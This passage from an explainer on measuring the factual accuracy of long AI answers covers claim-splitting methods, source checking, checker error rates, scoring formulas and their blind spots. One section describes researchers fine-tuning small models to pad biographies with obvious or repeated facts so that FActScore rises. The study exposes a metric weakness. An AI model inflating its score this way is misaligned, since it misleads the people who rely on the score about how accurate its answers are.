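Extra context can also make a true claim fail. "The album was released in 2018" needs the album's name, but a splitter might also add that it is a compilation, giving "The compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018." A source that confirms the year but doesn't call the album a compilation doesn't support the whole claim, so the correct year counts as an error.

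The harm is worse when the added context is false. If the splitter identified Curie as "Marie Curie, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", every claim about her birth or family would contain the wrong year, and a strict checker would have to reject them all.

Gunjal and Durrett estimated how often unnecessary context causes a claim to fail. They added context to 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and had a language model write source articles that left out one of the added facts. They judged that unnecessary context caused 1.7% of claims to fail with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At those rates, biographies with 30 claims each would have about one such failure in every two biographies with SAFE's method and three per biography with the simple prompt. The rates with real sources are probably lower, because these articles were built to expose the problem.

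### Removing repeats

Exact duplicates are easy to remove and fairly rare. Metropolitansky and Larson started with 73,681 claims from four splitters and deleted only 452 as duplicates of another claim from the same sentence.

Overlapping claims are harder to deal with. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. No two are identical, but an answer that was right about the museum would get credit for it several times.

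The same habit can cause one error to be counted several times. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's splitter often produces a series of claims in which each repeats the last and adds a detail. For Curie, that could give "Curie won a prize in 1912", "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912" and "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", and the one wrong year would count as three errors. The worked examples in FActScore's prompt follow the same pattern, and examples seem to influence a splitter more than instructions do. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced identical lists of claims for the sentence about John Nash.

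### Four splitters on the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the most complete comparison of named methods, using GPT-4o throughout. It included DnD, another method from 2024, which splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
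| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

The middle two columns show the main trade-off, which is between leaving out opinions and keeping facts. VeriScore leaves out nearly all the opinions but also almost half the facts, while DnD keeps nearly all of both. Claimify comes closest to separating them, but its developers designed the test. GPT-4o both split the sentences and judged the results, though the researchers checked samples of its judgements by hand and mostly agreed.

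The last column comes from comparing verdicts. For each claim, GPT-4o wrote a second version with as much context as possible, and an automatic checker searched Google for evidence on both. A claim had enough context if the added context made no important difference. With Claimify, the two versions got opposite verdicts for 11.5% of claims. In another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one didn't support the longer one. For example, if a text calls Stephen Miller "the architect" of a US immigration policy and the splitter writes "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may return evidence about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

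Two checks from 2026 found fewer errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented its answer, and 13, almost one per answer, didn't make sense alone. The lists left out three others. For *VetScore*, a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 passages and found problems with how 11 were split, mostly small changes of meaning or incomplete splitting. None of the lists had invented or missing information. Correcting the 11 faulty lists changed those passages' scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120 passages.

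These figures are encouraging, but the samples are small and the researchers were grading splits from their own systems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* used a better design, in which three of the researchers judged claims from four methods without knowing which method produced them. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitters and found that one still added context that wasn't in the source.

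The older methods are still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, keeps VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. GPT-5 may well omit fewer facts than GPT-4o did.

### Causes, comparisons and order

Splitting most easily loses the connections between facts. An atomic claim carries one piece of information, while words such as "because", "before" and "more than" link two. All three statements below are false, but every claim in the second column is true:

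| Statement | Claims after splitting | What got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Chemistry prize because she had won the 1903 Physics prize. | She won the 1911 Chemistry prize. She won the 1903 Physics prize. | The false reason |
| Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize before the Physics prize. | She won the Chemistry prize. She won the Physics prize. | The false order |
| Uranium is more radioactive than radium. | Uranium is radioactive. Radium is radioactive. | The false comparison |

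A "therefore" between two sentences is even easier to lose, because most splitters work on one sentence at a time.

Song and colleagues couldn't decide whether a sentence about Chuck Norris described one state or several. It said that his victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. One source could confirm the victory and another the reputation, but the claim that the victory solidified his reputation would still be unchecked.

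A splitter can list the connection as a separate claim. Russell's definition allows this, since Wanner and colleagues count events as individuals, and one event can cause another. The first statement in the table would then score 67% (two out of three) instead of 100%. But a claim about a connection must mention both things it connects, so it can't be very short. Song and colleagues found that claims from GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. They expect checkers to mark long claims as inconclusive more often.

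Some newer methods keep more of the original context with each claim. TriQua attaches qualifiers to the basic fact they belong to and treats the result as one claim. In one experiment, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) split a claim into atomic facts but had the model check each fact a second time with the full original claim in view.

Huang and colleagues check whole sentences and give their checker the full research report each sentence came from, which can show what a "therefore" or a "this" refers to. They found that models writing such reports reverse causes, drop qualifiers and merge separate facts into misleading claims. A list of short claims can hide all of these errors, so whole sentences suit research reports better. Checking whole sentences means failing a long sentence for one wrong date, but that seems acceptable in research reports, where a reversed cause can undermine a conclusion.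 Splitting loses less in biographies, where a typical error is a wrong date or title.

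## How each claim is checked against sources

After splitting an answer, a checker has to find evidence about each claim and decide whether it backs the claim. Take the false claim from the Curie example, that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. An automatic checker that searches for evidence would typically go through four steps:

1. Write a query, such as "Marie Curie Nobel Prize in Chemistry year".
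2. Retrieve a few passages, perhaps including one that gives the year as 1911.
3. Compare the claim with the passages.
4. Give a verdict, which here should be that the claim is wrong.

A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict. A query that includes "1912" may return mostly pages that mention 1912. If every retrieved passage is about the Physics prize, the language model has no relevant evidence to compare with the claim. People check claims in much the same way, though less formally, but they can keep reading until they find the relevant line.

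### What the verdicts mean

For FActScore, Min and colleagues used the labels "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. Some newer methods separate the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and performance, describes a checker that answers "true", "false" or "unsure". *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding and correcting errors, uses "true", "false" and "unverified".

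| What the checker finds | FActScore | GPT-5 card | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the claim | Supported | True | True |
| Evidence against it | Not supported | False | False |
| No clear evidence | Not supported | Unsure | Unverified |
| The claim is off the subject | Irrelevant | Left off the list of claims | No separate label |

A claim that a source doesn't mention is more likely to be false if the source would normally include it. One biography in the FActScore study listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but Wikipedia's page on her doesn't mention the film and its page on the film doesn't mention her. The claim was labeled "not supported", and it is probably false, because a film page normally lists the main cast. Another biography claimed that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. This claim got the same label, and his page doesn't mention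 it either, but plenty of people give to charity without anyone adding it to Wikipedia.

The "irrelevant" label mainly stops an answer from earning credit for facts attached to a false claim. For example, a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia named a television show that the checkers said she had not appeared in. They marked the separate claim that it was a television show irrelevant, even though it was true. They also used the label when a system wrote about the wrong person, as when a request for a biography of John Estes produced facts about the actor William Estes.

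A source can also be wrong. Wikipedia's text said the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director, but a table listed only one. A system that repeated the text would be wrong even though it matched what Wikipedia said.

### The FActScore study of 2023

Min and colleagues' human study tested models that are long out of date, but its detailed account of how people check claims is still useful. The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across four world regions and five levels of prominence. They requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine.

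Freelancers corrected the machine-written lists of claims, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other freelancers, who had named fact-checking as their expertise, then checked every claim against English Wikipedia. All of them had taken a two-hour qualification test. Two people separately checked the same claims for a tenth of the data.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
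|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Agreement between two checkers | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Factual precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Factual precision without irrelevant claims | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The last row is a rough recalculation from the published share of each label. The published scores count irrelevant claims as rejected. This lowered PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points, to 71.5%, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The lower score makes it look more inaccurate than it was. Most of the claims it lost credit for were irrelevant, and only about one in eight of all its claims lacked support in Wikipedia.

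All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the least prominent. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search for information. This was surprising because earlier studies of short answers had found that models with search did well on rare subjects.

Accuracy also fell towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Someone who rates the whole answer after reading the opening carefully and skimming the rest would therefore check the most accurate part most closely.

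PerplexityAI's citations were no guide to accuracy. It gave citations for 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### How often the human checkers were wrong

To see why PerplexityAI did worse than expected, Min and colleagues went through 30 of its rejected claims, chosen at random.

| What the researchers found | Claims |
|---|---|
| A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim | 13 |
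| Wikipedia should have mentioned it if it were true, but didn't | 7 |
| The claim was subjective | 5 |
| The checker had made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim was irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

The checkers were wrong on 10% of the claims they rejected, though with only 30 claims the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. They had usually missed something that wasn't on the person's own page. For example, one checker rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul* because only the newspaper's page mentions it.

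Correcting 10% of the rejections would raise PerplexityAI's score by only about one point, because the checkers rejected few of its claims. Wrongly accepted claims, which this audit didn't cover, could matter more. If checkers had been wrong about 5% of the claims they accepted, the score would be 3.6 points too high. These mistakes are also more worrying because the experiments on whole answers suggest that people are more likely to miss an error than to invent one.

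In a separate audit, the researchers searched the whole web to check 30 rejected claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found that three were true. One of the three gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia.

Some claims have no clear verdict. When two checkers disagreed, about 70% of the cases were open to debate and about 21% were plain mistakes. For example, Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title because he was known for inventing the metal detector, but according to the text, someone else had invented it decades earlier. One checker could reasonably mark "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" as supported because of the title, and another could reasonably mark it as unsupported because of the text. Such cases were rare in biographies, where overall agreement was 91%, but they would be more common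 with questions that experts still argue about.

### Replacing the checkers with a program

Checking by hand was too slow for comparing many models, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. Each biography is about a known person, so the program doesn't need to search for the right Wikipedia page. It splits that person's page into passages of up to 256 tokens, retrieves the five most relevant to the claim, and gives them to a language model with the claim and the question "True or False?"

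Giving ChatGPT the passages brought its estimate of the factual precision of InstructGPT's claims much closer to the human figure of 42.5%. Its estimate was 82.1% without the passages and 47.6% with them.

Even with passages to read, a model can accept a false claim because it seems likely. A smaller model, Inst-LLAMA, accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of his name. To catch such errors, the researchers added a test that hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given similar text in Wikipedia. The test found a passage calling Oboh a Canadian architect and rejected the claim. The combined checker accepts a claim only if both the model and the word test accept it.

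The researchers also tried having the model turn each claim into a question, answer it from the passages and compare the answer with the claim. This worked worse because many of the questions were vague. For example, the model turned the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect into "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and found the answer "Vice President". That answer was also correct, but it didn't match "architect", so the model rejected the claim.

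### Why a small error in the average can hide many wrong verdicts

Min and colleagues report that their automatic checker estimates a model's average score with an error of less than 2%. The share of individual verdicts it gets wrong could be higher.

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. A checker wrongly rejects 12 of these and wrongly accepts 12 of the other 40. It still accepts 60 claims, so its overall score is correct even though 24 of its verdicts are wrong.

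Something close to this seems to have happened. Min and colleagues also tested individual verdicts, using a measure called F1. It combines the share of the checker's rejections that were correct with the share of unsupported claims that it caught:

F1 = 2 × correct rejections ÷ (2 × correct rejections + wrong rejections + wrong acceptances)

F1 is not the same as accuracy, but the published figures allow an estimate. A checker that rejected every claim in ChatGPT's biographies would get an F1 of 58.3%, which means that about 41% of those claims were unsupported. The combined checker, using Inst-LLAMA, had an F1 of 70.5%. Its average was almost exactly right, so its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have been about equally common. In that case

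share of wrong verdicts = 2 × share of unsupported claims × (1 − F1) = 2 × 0.41 × 0.295 ≈ 24%

The last column below follows the same reasoning, adjusted for how far each checker overestimated or underestimated the score. The figures are approximate because the researchers measured F1 on claims that people had corrected, but measured the average scores on the splitter's uncorrected claims.

| Checker, on ChatGPT's biographies | Estimated score (human: 58.3%) | F1 | Wrong verdicts, approximately |
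|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 90.1% | 25.4% | 38% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 65.1% | 80.2% | 15% |
| Inst-LLAMA with passages and word test | 58.7% | 70.5% | 24% |

The checker with the best average got more individual claims wrong than ChatGPT did with the same passages. ChatGPT's estimate was too high because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. A coin toss comes within 8.3 points of the human score, hardly worse than ChatGPT with passages, but only because that score is near 50%.

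The figure of less than 2% also depends on picking the right checker for each system. The combined checker was 1.4 points off for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but its score for PerplexityAI was 9.9 points too low. ChatGPT with passages was only 0.8 points off for PerplexityAI, but its scores for the other two were 5.1 and 6.8 points too high. People must check some of a new model's answers before anyone can tell which checker suits it. Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they agree.

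Both checkers ranked the three systems in the right order, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 on biographies written by 12 models and by people. They are therefore useful for comparing models, even if neither is safe for deciding whether a particular claim is true. When a researcher averages over 500 biographies, true claims wrongly rejected can offset false claims wrongly accepted. Those errors still matter to a reader who wants to know which date to trust, or to a developer whose program deletes every rejected claim.

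The researchers tested automatic scoring outside biographies only in a small trial. They asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on language technology and checked the claims against an archive of such papers. The automatic score was 73.6%, about seven points higher than the researchers' own score of 66.2%.

### Where the automatic checker goes wrong

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when checking claims against source passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, ChatGPT had the right passage, but the other passages led it to the wrong verdict. Only one mistake occurred when ChatGPT was given the right passage alone.

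Finding evidence was the weak point. The researchers tried three search methods, and F1 varied by less than one point. Better search didn't help much because some claims have no single passage to find. To reject a claim that an actor appeared in a particular film, a checker may have to read the whole page and notice that the film isn't mentioned.

Newer models can read whole pages, which should help with such cases. But to check facts that appear on other pages, like Arbore's work for the newspaper, the checker needs to search more widely.

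### Checkers that search the web

The GPT-5 card gives the full instructions for one such checker. OpenAI used it on answers to prompts from two public tests, FActScore and LongFact. LongFact asks for detailed answers about specific things and broad topics. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the claims relevant to the prompt. These go in groups of ten to another copy of o3, which can run up to three web searches for each claim. It must give its reasoning for every verdict and list web addresses with the relevant excerpts, so that a person can check its work.

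The second copy of o3 also receives the original prompt and the full answer, which helps it correct mistakes made when the answer was split into claims. If the evidence contradicts the first copy's wording of a claim but not what the answer said, o3 is instructed not to count an error. A checker given only the extracted claim can't make that distinction.

The card doesn't explain how "unsure" verdicts affect the error rate. Suppose a checker marks 80 claims as true, 5 as false and 15 as unsure. The error rate is 5% if unsure claims count as correct, about 6% if they are left out, and 20% if they count as errors, as they would in FActScore. An answer about an obscure subject could look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on this choice.

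With this checker, OpenAI found that GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access. Because o3 was grading its own answers, it may have missed some of their errors. But any leniency towards its own answers would have favoured o3, and it still did much worse.

Searching the web makes evidence easier to find, including conflicting evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define a claim as supported if at least one passage clearly backs it. This works reasonably well with a small, consistent source. On the open web, at least one page probably backs almost any popular mistake, so this definition can count false claims as supported.

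Their method therefore weighs passages against each other. After replacing pronouns with names, as SAFE does, it retrieves passages for each claim, and a language model estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict the claim. The model also compares the passages with one another. A passage from a reliable source starts with a high probability of being true, such as 0.99, and one from a less reliable source starts lower. Every claim starts at 0.5. The method then combines all of this into a final probability for each claim:

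- above 0.5: true
- below 0.5: false
- exactly 0.5: unverified

A claim stays at 0.5 if no passage is relevant to it, so "unverified" usually means that the search found nothing useful. But a claim that reaches 0.51 because of one doubtful page gets the same label as a claim at 0.99, so it would make sense to have a person review the claims near 0.5. Somebody also has to decide which sources are reliable, and that choice can settle a disputed claim before the search begins.

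When an answer already cites its sources, a checker can skip the search and compare each claim with the source it cites. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) does this for research reports.

### What AI developers measure

OpenAI also ran a similar check on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access picked out the factual claims and marked minor and major errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, gives the results:

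| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

OpenAI tested the grader by having people judge the extracted claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. In the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. That is plausible, given how many errors people miss, but the card gives no figure for how often each side was right. Including claims with known answers would have made the test more convincing.

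The 25% disagreement is also large compared with the error rates. If the grader marked 13% of claims as wrong, as it did for GPT-4o, and people marked no more than that, they would disagree on at most 26% of claims, even if they never marked the same one. For the GPT-5 reasoning version, the limit would be 9%. The claims in the test were therefore probably harder or more doubtful than usual, though OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose them. Agreement on ordinary claims may be much higher than 75%.

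The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The same grader judged all four models, so if it was too strict or too lenient, that should affect them all similarly, unless one model's errors are harder to spot. The gap between GPT-5's 4.5% and o3's 12.7% is large enough that GPT-5 probably made fewer errors.

Comparing figures from different reports is much riskier. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 lists 1.1% of claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 as incorrect and 7.3% of its answers as having a major error. If those figures are right, the model's error rate was much lower for claims than in the original GPT-5 card, but higher for answers. OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grader.

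Some of OpenAI's claim-level results from 2026 are relative figures. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. That could mean a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.5, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT 5.5*, that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than the earlier model's on conversations where users had reported a false statement. This can be literally true only if at most 81% of the earlier model's claims were correct, so OpenAI may have meant that the new model's claims were 23% less likely to be false. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.5 makes many more claims, which gives each answer more chances to contain a false one.

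OpenAI went back to judging whole answers for GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and reports how often a new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better on both measures than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Checking for one flagged error is simpler than checking a whole answer because the grader knows where to look, but it misses any new errors the model makes.

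## How claim verdicts are combined, and what the score leaves out

Checking a long answer claim by claim produces a list of verdicts, such as 36 claims supported and 4 not supported. Researchers usually reduce the list to factual precision, the percentage of claims that are supported, which here is 90%. Precision doesn't account for length, so an answer that makes a single correct claim scores higher, at 100%.

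### Giving credit for saying more

The usual remedy is to combine precision with a rough measure of how much the answer says. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set out the standard formulas, which they credit to the developers of SAFE:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall up to K = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that researchers expect from a full answer. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it is 0 if no claim has support. (The F1 in the last section graded checkers, while this one grades answers.) With K at 40, some possible answers score as follows:

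| Supported claims | Precision | Recall up to 40 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

F1 puts the 36-of-40 answer well ahead of the short one, as most readers would. But the 30-of-60 answer also beats the short one, even though half of its claims lack support. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

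F1 = 2 × supported claims ÷ (all claims + K)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1. For the 10-of-10 answer that threshold is 20%, so adding a guess with a 25% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. It would also lower the expected precision from 100% to about 93%.

Researchers choose K, and their choice can decide which answer scores higher. With K at 10 instead of 40, the short answer scores 1.00 and the 36-of-40 answer 0.95. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the number of correct claims expected for the type of question. "Recall" is also a loose term here, because any supported claim counts, even if the question didn't call for it. Unless someone filters out irrelevant claims, an answer to a question about Marie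 Curie could reach full recall with 40 true statements about Warsaw.

Each answer's score then goes into an average for the model. Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes 40 claims, of which 20 are supported. Averaging the two precision scores gives 75%, while pooling the claims gives 21 out of 41, or 51%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues average the scores, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

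A much stricter rule calls a whole text false if any claim in it is false, as Huang and colleagues do for single sentences. This rule might be right for instructions on giving a drug, where one wrong step can do harm. For most long answers, though, it mainly measures length. If every claim has a 99% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims will be entirely true 90% of the time, and an answer with 40 claims only 67% of the time.

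### How checker errors add up

All of these formulas assume that the verdicts are correct. Suppose instead that a checker passes 95% of true claims and also, by mistake, 20% of false ones. If *p* is the share of claims that are really true, then

measured precision = 0.95 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

| Claims that are really true | Measured precision | Rejected claims that are really false |
|---|---|---|
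| 50% | 57.5% | 94% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 64% |
| 99% | 94.3% | 14% |

This checker's score is too high for answers that are less than 80% true and too low for those that are more than 80% true. The score also understates the differences between models. If 90% of one model's claims are true and 99% of another's are, their scores differ by less than 7 points instead of 9.

The last column matters to anyone who wants to use the individual verdicts. If 90% of 1,000 claims are true, the checker rejects 80 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones, so 80 of its 125 rejections are right. If 99% are true, it rejects 8 of the 10 false claims and about 50 of the 990 true ones, so only about one in seven of its rejections is right, even though its error rates haven't changed. As models improve, a larger share of a checker's rejections will be wrong, unless checkers improve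 too.

If the two pass rates are known, it's easy to correct the average:

*p* = (measured precision − 0.20) ÷ 0.75

One way to estimate the rates is to test the checker on claims with known answers. But a small error in the estimate can make the corrected score invalid for an accurate model. If the checker actually passes 97% of true claims, an answer that is 99% true gets a measured score of 96.2%, which the formula corrects to an impossible 102%. The rates can also differ between systems, as the uneven results of Min and colleagues' checkers suggest.

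Checker errors distort the verdict even more under the one-false-part rule. A true answer with 40 claims has to pass 40 checks, and if the checker passes 95% of true claims, the answer will pass all 40 only 13% of the time. For 96% of such answers to pass, the checker would have to pass 99.9% of true claims. None of the checkers described so far comes close to that, so combining separate checks into one verdict for a whole answer is risky.

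### Trivial claims, vital claims and padding

Even if every verdict is correct, a score that weights all claims equally can mislead. If one in ten claims in an answer about a drug is wrong, the answer scores 90%, whether the error is in the dose or the approval date.

Weighting every claim equally also lets a model raise its score by padding. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating obviously supported facts such as "Biden is a human" ten times. To test how far this could go, they fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies that either state only obvious things or repeat one easy fact. They then scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without their own filter, also called Core.

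| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's empty biographies look far more factual than Mistral's ordinary ones when judged by FActScore alone. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

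Core sits between splitting and checking. It first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only obvious facts)

Core gives more weight to claims that are less likely given only obvious facts, which for a biography might be that the subject is a person and exists. A language model estimates each claim's probability, and the weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. From a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, it would keep the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 and drop "Michael Collins was a pilot". This also helps prevent one wrong year from counting as three errors, because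 Core keeps only one version of the claim.

In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the altered biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher with Core.

The filter also lowers the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, which Jiang and colleagues scored with SAFE, ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of that drop may reflect undeserved credit being removed, but there were no human verdicts to check this against. Core also weights claims by how surprising they are rather than how important. A person's middle name is harder to guess than their nationality, so it gets a higher weight, though few readers care about it. A wrong dose that passes the filter still counts as one claim among many.

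### True claims that add up to a falsehood

Splitting an answer into claims can lose the connections between facts, as in the false statements about Curie and radium. Two experiments measured how much this matters when every separate claim is true.

A biography that merges two people can still get a FActScore of 100% if a Wikipedia page supports each claim. For example, Dick Hanley the swimmer was born in 1936, and Dick Hanley the American football coach died in 1970. A model that confuses them could write about one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, gave language models passages retrieved for each name, and asked for a biography. One biography, of John Hemming, combined three different men.

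Their corrected score, D-FActScore, changes how the claims are checked:

1. Put claims into groups, so that each group contains the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

The John Hemming biography falls from 100% to 71% under this method. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

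| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | D-FActScore, automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The correction changes the ranking because Llama mostly copied sentences from the passages it was given, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping people with the same name apart. The automatic version ranks the models correctly, but for Llama it finds only about half the drop that people found. These are old models, and shared names are the worst case, so the drop would be smaller for a typical set of biographies. The method also needs a source with one page per person. On the open web, somebody would first have to work out which pages are about which person.

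Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, changed the order of events instead. Their example is a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with another man. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, had GPT-4o mini split each one into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth new story in the new order. They call the test set MontageLie. Its difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order:

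shuffle degree = reversed pairs ÷ all pairs

The easy version reverses 80% to 90% of pairs, and the hardest reverses only 5% to 15%. Several kinds of judge then scored the correct and misleading summaries against the source. The figures below give the chance that a judge scores a correct summary above a misleading one, so 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Judge | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
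|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text at once | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

Claim-level checking fails completely here, as it must, because the two summaries contain the same claims. Reading the whole text works better, though not well. DoveScore, the researchers' own repair, keeps the separate claims and adds a score for their order:

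DoveScore = α × event precision × order score + (1 − α) × precision of other claims

α is the share of claims that describe events, and the order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree among the events that passed the check. DoveScore is a big improvement on FActScore, but it beats the same model reading the whole text by only one point. The formula helps to explain why. If a text reports five true events and swaps two neighbouring ones, one of the ten pairs is reversed and the score falls to 0.90. A checker that wrongly rejects one of five events in a correct summary lowers its score to 0.80. A single wrong verdict can therefore hide the difference that DoveScore is supposed to detect.

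The largest models tested were open ones with up to 70 billion parameters, and today's best models may detect a wrong order more often. The test also used fictional stories that a model had deliberately rearranged, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers mislead in this way.

Neither repair deals with false causal claims in general, such as the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Chiang and Lee give a similar example and leave the problem to future work.

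### What the answer should have said

Checking claim by claim can't detect missing content, because an omission leaves no claim to check. LLM judges that read the whole answer often overlook omissions too. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a test that measures missing content by setting out beforehand what a complete answer should contain. It covers 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question shows a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what its main ingredients are and how to prepare it.

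For each question, a language model drafted a description of a good answer from web research, and trained annotators corrected it. The description sorts content into three levels of importance: Answer-Critical, Valuable and Context. It also records how facts relate to each other. An answer must include every item from some lists, such as the core ingredients of a dish, but can include any few items from others, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient. Other facts are steps whose order matters, comparisons or connections.

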